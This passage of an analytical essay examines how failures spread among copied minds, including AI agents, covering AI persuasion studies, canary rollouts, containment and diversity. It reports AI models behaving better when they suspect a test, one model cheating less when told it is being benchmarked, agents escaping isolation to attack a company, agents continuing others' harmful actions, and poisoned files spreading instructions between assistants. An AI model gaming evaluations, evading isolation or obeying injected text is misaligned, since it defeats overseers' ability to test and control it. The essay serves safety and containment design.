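Most manipulation depends on what people believe and want, unlike flashing light, which acts on the brain directly. AI models are now the most persuasive speakers that researchers have tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite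 debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the AI models moved people about 14 points further and the elite debaters about 8 points further. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. So even the AI models failed to win over about half of the initial opponents. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may be harder to persuade.

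The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practicing with a coaching tool. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which speakers had made things up. This kind of persuasion doesn't require knowing a person's particular weak points, which may be why it worked moderately well on many kinds of people. The Go attacks, by contrast, beat one program almost every time and rarely beat the others.

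Five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. But a manipulator often needs someone to stay persuaded only long enough to act, and an attacker who wants a password needs the victim's trust for even less time than a fundraiser does. In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group who had chatted about something unrelated. Those who had talked to the canvassers, who came from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

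These experiments guaranteed that people would hear the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting where people might not hear it. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

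The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points. After five weeks, only about a third of the first group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

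Some people never encountered the quiet arguments, but that explains only part of the difference. If the arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing, and the people who encountered it did so in just a few conversations. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in persuasion studies has not carried over to the real world. No known message moves nearly everyone, and those that move many people require a quarter of an hour of their attention.

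### Do shared AI tools make people think alike?

AI tools could make people more uniform, because so many now consult the same few models. A company can also change what its chatbot tells every user. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were blatant, but they might miss a subtler slant.

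There is fairly good evidence that people who use the same tool produce more similar work. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects from their own cultures, and some participants had an AI suggest how to continue. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The same year, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed earlier brainstorming experiments and found that people who had used ChatGPT came up with a narrower range of ideas than people who had not.

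It is less clear that the tools make people's beliefs more alike. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues provides indirect evidence. Their chatbot argued against a basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, so a large effect would have made the two groups' views more similar. The effect was tiny, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was growing.

A smaller test on the same platform had a different result. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favorable view of social media to some and a balanced view to the others. The first group's opinions became 0.17 standard deviations more favorable than the second's, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A shared tool can therefore push many people in the same direction for at least a few weeks, if something makes them all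 raise the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that even if every side of a public debate had equal access to the most persuasive models, the companies that build them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

The more immediate danger for the operator of a copied workforce is that human reviewers may approve the copies' errors if they review the work with the help of an assistant started from the same template. The operator might think it has a thousand independent human reviewers when they are all repeating one model's opinion.

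### What copying adds to human weakness

Suppose an argument would persuade 48% of the people who now disagree with it, and luck plays no part in how each person responds. Someone who used it on a billion different opponents would persuade about 480 million of them. Someone who used it on a billion copies of one randomly chosen opponent would have a 48% chance of persuading all of them and a 52% chance of persuading none. The average number persuaded is the same, but whoever operates the copies risks having the whole population persuaded at once.

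An attacker who rehearses on a held copy can avoid those odds by sending the other copies only an argument that has already worked. People who want to manipulate humans can rehearse too, but they learn less from it. The tournament that Hackenburg and colleagues used to find good persuaders involved 9,475 conversations. A manipulator with that much practice could learn what works on people in general, but not how any one of them would have responded to a different sentence. The coaching tool let the debaters return to any point in their old conversations and see what the AI would have said there, but not how the other person would have replied, which a held copy would have shown. After two sessions with the tool, the debaters were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

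Rehearsing a message also helps little if the message never reaches its targets. The chatbot in the basic-income experiment had to wait for people to bring up the economy, and many never did. An attacker can choose when to approach a copy that deals with the public and what to talk about. But an operator can decide what each copy reads and when, whereas people choose their own television programs and chatbots.

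Known flaws are easier to screen out when copying one mind than when hiring different people. If a flaw affects 40% of humans, an operator can choose a template without it, and no copy will start with it. In the 61-country study, 46% of people showed none of the inconsistencies, so a template free of them should not be hard to find. An employer could test for the same weaknesses, but would have to test every applicant. Such selection works only for flaws that someone has thought to look for, while variation can also protect against unknown ones. The children who fell ill in 1997 came from a varied population, so the other viewers were safe even though nobody had tested them.

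## Testing on a few copies before exposing all of them

Screening a template misses flaws that nobody has thought to look for. An operator can keep such a flaw from disabling every copy at once by trying each new thing on a few copies first. These are *canary copies*, named after the birds that coal miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. Software companies often release updates this way. New code and settings trigger most incidents at Google, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that releasing updates this way can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, as Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis*.

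### The procedure

The operator picks the test copies, called canaries, at random from those that will eventually receive the new input, job or update, so that they have the same range of histories and tasks as the rest. An equal number of other copies carry on without it as controls. The operator compares the two groups because comparing the canaries with their own past, though simpler, would confuse the effects of an update with those of a busy week or a piece of bad news.

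If the canaries have to start from a saved state, the controls should too. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a widely used software-release program, recommends comparing a canary with a new installation of the old version that starts at the same time and handles the same amount of work. Otherwise a rested new copy might look better than a tired old one even if the update didn't improve it.

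The two groups also need separate records. In one of Google's examples, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails on 20% of requests, which makes the overall error rate only 1% and easy to miss. Google suggests watching no more than about a dozen measures. It also suggests starting with a small group and obvious signs such as crashes, then using larger groups to look for subtler problems. An operator of copied minds might watch ten thousand canaries for breakdowns, then a million for changes in judgment. The measures also have to track the relevant harm, which OpenAI's did not when it tested its sycophantic update.

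The operator should set the stopping rule before the trial, so that nobody can change it to explain away a bad result. Suppose one copy in a thousand normally breaks down each week. In a one-week trial with 10,000 canaries and 10,000 controls, about ten copies in each group should break down. If 30 canaries and 10 controls break down, the operator should stop, because chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand trials. If the groups have similar numbers of breakdowns, the operator enlarges the exposed group and waits again.

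Canaries running a risky update don't have to serve anyone at first. Google describes sending a duplicate of each request to the new version and discarding its replies. A canary could likewise read a customer's letter and draft an answer that nobody sends. This works less well for long conversations, because the customer is responding to the working copy's messages, so the canary's version of the conversation soon stops making sense.

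Canaries can also affect the controls. A canary's odd reply may change what a customer asks next, and a control may receive that question. Barriers between the groups reduce this effect and also keep a failing canary from passing its failure on.

### What a clean result proves

If nothing goes wrong in n independent situations, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate per situation is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. If each situation has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n situations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

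A thousand situations without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%. Most employers would accept that rate in one person, but if a billion copies each face one situation like those tested, it allows up to three million failures. Lowering that limit to ten would take 300 million situations without a failure.

The situations also have to be independent. If a thousand identical copies read the same message and react in the same way, the operator has run roughly one trial, and one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten copies in each of a hundred different situations count as about a hundred trials, and a thousand copies, each in its own situation, count as about a thousand. For a given number of canaries, it makes sense to spread them over as many kinds of work, customer and history as possible.

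The rule ignores everything the operator knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose 2% of past updates had a serious flaw that made copies fail in 1% of situations, and a new update has handled 300 situations without failing. The rule puts the failure rate below 1%, which means fewer than ten million failures among a billion copies. But the chance that this update has the flaw is now only about 0.1%, so the expected number of failures is about ten thousand. An operator who planned for ten million might hold back a valuable security fix. This calculation depends on the 2% figure, though, and an operator with a new kind of update has no such record to use.

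### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows what happens when a release isn't tried on a few machines first, and how little a run of successes can prove. CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files that the sensor used to recognize new kinds of attack. These files were meant for responding quickly to threats, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists staggered release for them only as a future plan.

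In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of file with 21 fields, but its sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the 21st field held a wildcard in tests and in the first releases. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. On July 19 a new file required a real comparison in that field. The program that checked files before release was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values, so it passed the file. The sensor then read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

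CrowdStrike had released four such files in March and April without trouble. They had run on a great many machines, but none of them had tested the 21st field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many of them ran critical services. By July 29, about 99% of the sensors were back online. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

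CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of its list, and required tests that put something other than a wildcard in every field. The data files now go first to canaries and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and that customers can set a slower schedule for critical machines or stay on one version of the files. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

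These are the companies' own accounts, but the technical explanation is detailed and fits the event. An operator of copied minds could easily repeat the mistake of gradually rolling out only the changes that look like software. It would test new versions of the template on a few copies first, but send a news bulletin or a new standing instruction to every copy in the same minute.

### How long to wait

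Suppose an operator gives an update to 1% of a billion copies on day 0, to 10% on day 7 and to all of them on day 14. A flaw that shows within a week harms ten million copies, but if it takes 30 days to show, every copy will already have it when the first ones fail.

The canaries are still useful in that case if someone is still watching them. The first ten million copies fail on day 30 and the next 90 million on day 37, so the operator has two weeks from the first failures until the remaining 900 million fail on day 44. That is long enough to restore the remaining copies to a state saved before the update, though they would lose what they have learned since. The operator can do this only if that state still exists, which is a good reason not to delete it on day 14.

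Five-week stages would catch the flaw while only ten million copies had it. They would also delay the update's benefits, losing about seven million copy-years of work if it raises output by 5%. If the flaw would make every copy lose a year's output, catching it early saves 990 million copy-years. The longer stages are therefore worth it if the chance of such a flaw is above about 0.7%. For an update that raises output by only 1%, the threshold is about 0.15%.

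An operator might get the same information sooner by running the canaries faster. Hanson expects that ems could run at very different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. A canary at ten times the usual speed would live through 30 days in three days, and ten thousand of them would cost as much as a hundred thousand ordinary copies, a tiny fraction of the cost of running a billion. But its customers would still run at normal speed, so it would have to spend the time with other fast minds or in a simulation. It would also miss any trigger tied to a calendar date.

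Security fixes are harder to release in stages, because copies stay vulnerable until they get the fix. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone attacks a known flaw. The chance of an attack before the last copies get the fix is about 13% with week-long stages and 51% with five-week stages. The danger may rise once the release begins, since an attacker who obtains a repaired copy can compare it with an old one to find the flaw. The Witty worm appeared a day after the fix for the flaw it used.

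With two stages of an hour each, the chance of an attack during the release would be under 0.1%. An hour would probably have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's fault, because each machine crashed when its programs next exchanged a routine message. But an hour would not be enough to reveal that a fix slowly makes a mind more suspicious of its colleagues. If the operator can recognize the attack, it is better to filter it out of incoming messages immediately and test the permanent repair on the canaries for longer.

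### When canaries mislead

A canary trial catches a problem only if the harm appears during the trial. Unlike an accident, an attack can be deliberately delayed until the trial ends. Someone who wants to disable a whole population can send a message that does nothing until a certain date or until a second message arrives. A template with a planted trigger would also pass every stage if the trigger did not occur during testing. Keeping the schedule and the canaries' identities secret makes an attack harder to time, but an attacker who is willing to wait a year does not need that information.

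Copies may also behave differently in a test because they suspect it is one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 AI models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For each of three companies, the newest model tested did better than the older ones. But models that can recognize tests when asked will not necessarily consider whether they are being tested while they work, or behave differently if they suspect they are.

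The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a test can make a template look worse than it is, and an operator might reject a harmless update.

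An experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying effect. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative. The result may not conflict with what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the added line also hinted at what the test was for.

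*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside group that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

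Canaries that do real work for customers largely avoid the problem of copies suspecting a test, because the work isn't staged. They may still behave better than usual if they know they are canaries. Suspicion matters most in trials of honesty and loyalty. It doesn't affect whether a counter overflows, and it probably has little effect on whether a mind deteriorates over time.

### Simulations and tests of loyalty

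An operator can't use real work to test how the first few copies respond to a coup or a ransom demand, so it has to stage these events, as Shulman proposes for testing loyalty. The operator can restore the copies' saved state after each test, so they never learn from experience what a test looks like.

Such tests would be more informative in the simulations Hanson expects, which ems cannot tell from reality. Suppose operators stage an order to seize a power station a thousand times for every real one. A copy that receives the order should think it is almost certainly a test, even when the order is real. Its behavior in the tests is then a fair guide to its behavior in the real event, and suspecting a test helps to keep it loyal. In routine work, real customers far outnumber staged ones, so a copy should assume that an ordinary customer is real.

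The simulations have to be very good, though. Hanson thinks it will usually cost too much to fill a virtual world with intelligent characters, and a convincing conspiracy needs several. If there is a telltale sign, every copy of the template is about equally likely to notice it. If copies are loyal only because they suspect a test, an attacker could also win them over by proving that the situation is real, perhaps by citing news too recent for a simulation to include. Suspicion may also make some minds behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a test because it thinks nothing there has consequences. An em might similarly dismiss a real fire as another exercise.

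### What canary copies are owed

Testing an update on an em, unlike testing one on a web server, calls for consent, because a faulty update could terrify the em or drive it mad. Operators can ask an em before they copy it, so that every test copy remembers agreeing. Hanson thinks that ems who can veto copying will feel more ownership of their existence. An em can also consent beforehand to unannounced tests up to a stated severity, which lets operators keep the timing secret.

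Despite that agreement, a canary needs a way to stop if it finds the experience unbearable two days later. The operator loses little by providing one, since a canary's request to stop is itself a sign of harm. Consent is also poor evidence that the terms are fair if the operator chose the template for its compliance. Shulman expects competition to favor emulations that willingly accept deletion, whereas self-concerned ones would try to escape.

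Restoring a harmed canary from an archive copy removes the lasting damage, but whether the canary survives is disputed. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember rather than a death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Even if the canary survives restoration, its suffering still happened. After a five-week stage it would also lose five weeks of its life, so it seems fairer to offer a choice between restoration and treatment that keeps its memories.

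There is also a statistical reason to keep trials small. If a thousand identical copies go through the same frightening situation, they count as about one trial, so 999 of them suffer for almost no information. A flaw that harms one copy in a hundred has a 95% chance of showing up among 300 test copies in varied situations, and would harm about three of them. In a population of a billion, the same flaw would harm about a hundred thousand copies if the trial started with 1% of them, and about ten million if there were no trial.

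## Stopping a failure from spreading between copies

A canary trial limits how many copies meet something new at first, but those copies still talk to the others. If one of them picks up a harmful idea or a malicious instruction, that copy can pass it on to others during ordinary work. A *firebreak* is a barrier to communication or access that keeps a failure inside one part of the population. How well firebreaks work depends largely on how many others each affected copy affects in turn.

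### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, written β (beta), is the number of copies that an affected copy contacts times the chance that each contact passes the failure on. If an affected copy contacts 20 others and has a 5% chance of affecting each one, the branching ratio is 1.

If β is below 1, each round of new failures is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. One affected copy then leads to 1/(1 − β) failures on average, counting its own, which is two at β = 0.5 and ten at β = 0.9. If β is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of unaffected copies. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard formula for the share S of the population that it reaches:

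S = 1 − e^(−βS)

A copy escapes only if no affected copy passes the failure to it. If each affected copy transmits the failure β times on average, and a share S of the population is affected, each copy receives an average of βS transmissions and has an e^(−βS) chance of receiving none. The share that escapes is therefore 1 − S = e^(−βS). Solved numerically, the affected share S is 18% at β = 1.1, 58% at β = 1.5, 80% at β = 2 and 94% at β = 3. The formula assumes that contacts are random and that affected copies do not recover.

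S is also the chance that a failure in one random copy sets off a large outbreak. At β = 1.5, 42% of such failures die out by chance, so seeing one die out doesn't show that the population is safe.

A shared template raises β because whatever persuaded the sender will probably persuade the recipient too. If each copy contacts ten others and a message works on 30% of the template's copies, β is 3. In a workforce of different people, the same message might work on only 5%, so ten contacts each would give a β of 0.5 and the message would die out. Mixing templates could lower β in the same way. Copies may also trust each other more than they trust strangers, since a message from another copy will sound like their own thinking.

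### What sealed groups can and cannot contain

An operator can divide the population into m equal groups that have no contact with each other. An outbreak that starts in one copy then reaches at most S/m of the population. With a billion copies in a thousand groups and β = 2, that is about 800,000 copies, or 0.08%, instead of 800 million.

Barriers between groups leak in practice, and leaks are more dangerous when the groups are large. Suppose one in every 100,000 affected copies manages to affect a copy in another group. An outbreak of 800,000 would cause about eight failures in other groups, and about six of those would grow into new outbreaks. If each group held only a thousand copies, an outbreak would affect about 800, and only about one outbreak in 125 would affect a copy in another group.

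The cap also depends on the failure starting in only one group. An attacker who can reach every group can start an outbreak in each. With a thousand groups and β = 2, affecting five copies in each group, or 5,000 in total, would set off outbreaks in nearly all of them. The failure would then reach about 80% of the population, the same share as without barriers.

A failure can also spread past technical barriers by persuasion. An operator might stop copies from sharing passwords, tools and files but still let them exchange messages. A copy that accepts a harmful request then carries it out with its own permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add the branching ratios of the two routes. If technical access gives a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion gives 0.4, neither could sustain an outbreak alone, but their sum of 1.2 allows one that reaches 31% of the population. If persuasion alone gives 1.5, an outbreak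 can reach at least 58%, however many groups the technical barriers create. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded copy also passes on the technical compromise. If it can't, an outbreak needs one route's ratio to exceed 1, so the sum is the more cautious figure for an audit.

Barriers between copies don't protect against a trigger that reaches every copy directly, such as a date or a news bulletin. In the running example, the annual chance of a shared failure is 0.5%. If all of that risk comes from such triggers, perfect barriers leave the expected shortfall at 51%. If half of it comes from spread between copies, they reduce the expected shortfall to about 26%.

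A trigger may also reach only some copies directly, with the failure then spreading from them to others. If the trigger directly affects a share g, the formula becomes S = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−βS). With g at 1% and β at 0.9, about 7% of the population fails, even though β is below 1. Barriers could protect the other 6% but not the original 1%.

### Outbreaks among AI agents

*Agent Smith* (2024), the source of the doctored image that spread through a million simulated agents, also modeled recovery. Under the paper's formula, with an 80% chance of transmission, the share of carriers settles at 75% if 10% of them lose the image in each round of conversations, and falls to zero if 40% do. *Prompt Infection* (2024) found that malicious text also spread quickly at first, then more slowly as clean agents became scarce.

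Later experiments used stronger models and more ordinary kinds of work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact each other, but they read files that other people's assistants had written. All the assistants in each simulation ran the same model. The researchers planted one poisoned file, and in groups of 3 to 12, its message entered the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

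In groups of 30 with three poisoned files, the message reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the group. Assistants infected early passed it on to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. For those ratios, the formula predicts final shares of 57% to 85% when a tenth of the population is affected at the start, which is close but a little low. One reason may be that files stay in circulation. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 simulation time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the next infected file could infect it again. Daily resets would therefore offer little protection to copies that share files.

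*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers used an AI model to develop ideas that agents would adopt and openly pass on, then tested the ideas in teams of six agents and in chains of up to ten handovers. In the chains, agents that had written an idea into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts. At that rate, an idea would keep spreading if each agent carrying it met at least two others. But harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and some models were much more resistant than others. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

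Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome the warning. Warned agents often talked infected ones out of the idea. On an imitation social network, where agents were more suspicious, the same method of developing messages failed to produce a successful one. The researchers also found no ideas spreading very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They call the risk real but currently limited.

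Part of the disagreement may come from the setting, since an assistant has more reason to trust a file from its user than a stranger's post. The attacker's effort also matters. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took about 4,000 trial runs to develop a message that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, which would be a small number for an attacker who has a copy and wants to reach a billion others.

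A failure can also spread through work that nobody designed to spread it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), four AI models took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of 20 ordinary tasks. When the models instead took over work in which another agent had already started doing something harmful, they continued it in 40% to 95% of cases. β depends on this higher rate, which an operator would miss by testing copies one at a time.

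### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If copies are trained on each other's work, a flaw may spread through data that contains nothing suspicious. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, produce lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model could become fond of cats too, as long as both came from the same base model.

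Later work suggests that a shared base helps greatly but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used very small models. When the teacher and the student were the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every untreated control in 97% of runs, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, this happened in only 19% of runs, by a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families.

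Skills and hidden triggers can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions during testing differed from those during training. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model.

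In these experiments the effect came from training, so copies with fixed weights would not acquire a trait this way just by reading each other's work. An em learns from whatever it reads, but nobody knows whether brains have a similar weakness. AI developers would be prudent to keep a suspect group's output out of the training data for every model with the same base, even if that output looks harmless.

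### What isolation costs and what should cross

Copies in separate groups cannot pool what they learn, and each group needs its own specialists. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which defenses against spread also impaired collaboration. Copies that work together can do much more, whether helpful or harmful. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active at one stage quickly joined an attack on another company, and that together the agents did things none could have done alone.

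If dividing the copies into sealed groups lowered output by 1%, a population of a billion would lose ten million copy-years a year. That is twice its average loss from shared failure in the running example, so the barriers would reduce output by more than they saved on average, even if they prevented every shared failure. An operator might still accept that loss to avoid the worst year. Complete isolation also blocks help, such as a warning from copies that have already seen the attack.

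A less drastic arrangement is to let only a few kinds of message pass between copies. Test results and orders in a fixed format leave little room for persuasion, though even lists of numbers can pass on a trait if someone trains a copy on them. Nagaraj and Lee recommend marking each message with its source, so that a copy can distinguish its operator's instructions from another copy's request. They also recommend that a request from another copy never carry the operator's permissions, and that operators limit who may message whom.

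Screening can concentrate on the most widely read files. In the 30-assistant simulations, more than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The spread also relied on an outside service that put a fresh copy of the message into each new file, so restricting which outside services the assistants could reach would have prevented that recopying.

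The operator also has to look for unintended channels between copies. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing AI agents and showed that in one of them, two supposedly separate runs could exchange information under the default settings. Another setup, which gave each run its own network, blocked the same kind of exchange.

### Automatic halts

An operator can avoid many of the drawbacks of isolation by leaving the groups connected and closing the barriers only when an outbreak begins. The barriers have to close automatically, because an outbreak can spread faster than people react, as the Slammer worm did. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, a one-minute delay by a human supervisor lasts nearly 17 hours.

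False alarms limit how sensitive the halt can be. Stopping a billion copies for an hour loses about 114,000 copy-years, so 44 false alarms a year would lose as much time as shared failure does on average. Stopping one group of a million for an hour loses only about 114 copy-years, so it makes sense to cut communication between all the groups at the first alarm but stop work only in the group that raised it. This also limits the harm from an attacker who fakes an alarm, which could otherwise disable the whole population. The halt should cover shared files as well as conversations, or the failure may start spreading again when the copies resume work.

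Affected copies should have no say in when the halt ends, since they may not know anything is wrong. The people in charge can also end a halt too early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents involved in the July attack first turned a shared software server into a message board, and that their activity crashed the server on July 4. The company closed one known security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed its tests. The people leading the response did not yet understand how the agents had been communicating, though another team had seen signs of the message board in late May. By July 8 the agents had built a new one, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until July 19.

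A sensible rule would require whoever lifts a halt to explain how the failure spread and what now prevents it, and then to reconnect one group before the others. If nobody can explain the failure, the groups could go back to work separately while the investigation continues.

The power to order or end a halt is simplest to assign when one organization runs every copy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that only such an organization can act on the whole system without help from others. If several companies run copies of one template in a shared marketplace, they need to agree beforehand who can order a halt and who can end it. On the open internet there may be nobody to make that agreement with, and an operator can disconnect only its own copies.

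## Making copied minds differ on purpose

Differences between copies can protect them even from a trigger that reaches all of them directly, if the trigger depends on a feature that varies among them. An operator can vary anything from random details of the software to the kind of mind that does the work. In general, deeper differences remove more kinds of flaw.

### How deep the differences go

The shallowest option is to give each copy small, secret, random variations. Many operating systems already do this with programs. They load a program's parts at random places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who needs a particular address has to guess it. If there are 65,536 equally likely arrangements, and an attacker sends a billion copies an attack that works on only one arrangement, the attack takes over about 15,000 copies. Many of the others may crash.

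Such variation helps against an attack only if the attack depends on the details that vary. Moving a program around in memory doesn't correct its arithmetic, and moving an emulation's data around wouldn't make the person less susceptible to flattery. For an AI model, the equivalent might be small random changes to the weights, or a random rewording of each message before the model reads it. That could defeat a strange string of characters tuned to the exact weights, but probably not an argument that works through its meaning. An attacker who knows how the operator generates the variations can make many variants of a stolen copy and search for an attack that works on most of them. Random variation can also prevent some accidents, such as a counter overflowing in every copy on the same day.

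Giving copies different memories and training can remove shared flaws that depend on what a copy knows or has practiced. For example, a copy with years of experience as an auditor may see through a fraud that fools copies who work in sales. Giving copies different instructions is less reliable. Begin and colleagues found that assigning AI traders roles such as skeptic or domain expert lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that different instructions made almost no difference to whether AI-written programs failed on the same tests.

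An operator could also edit some of the copied minds directly, for instance by weakening a fear that attackers have learned to exploit. An edit can remove a known flaw, and editing groups differently keeps one bad edit from harming every copy. Edits are less promising against unknown flaws, because nobody knows which edit would remove them and any edit may add a new flaw.

Using a different template removes shared traits that are peculiar to one person or one training run. These could be substantial, since schizophrenia, for example, is far more common in the identical twins of people who have it than in the general population. But a second human template still has the biases that nearly all humans share, and AI models from different companies may also be more alike than they seem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems can share, including training data, ancestry,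 training methods and surrounding tools. Buying from a second vendor changes the training methods and part of the ancestry, but usually not the public text that both models learned from.

The most thorough way to make the minds differ is to use different architectures, such as an emulation working beside an AI model, or either of them beside a conventional program that applies fixed rules. A program that enforces a simple spending limit won't approve a payment above it, however clever the argument for the payment. Ghanem expects such fixed checks to restore independence for the faults they cover. A new type of neural network may not be different enough. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on one, and it still lost most of its games to a newly trained attacker. If the operator's instructions are wrong, even very different minds may all follow them.

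### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

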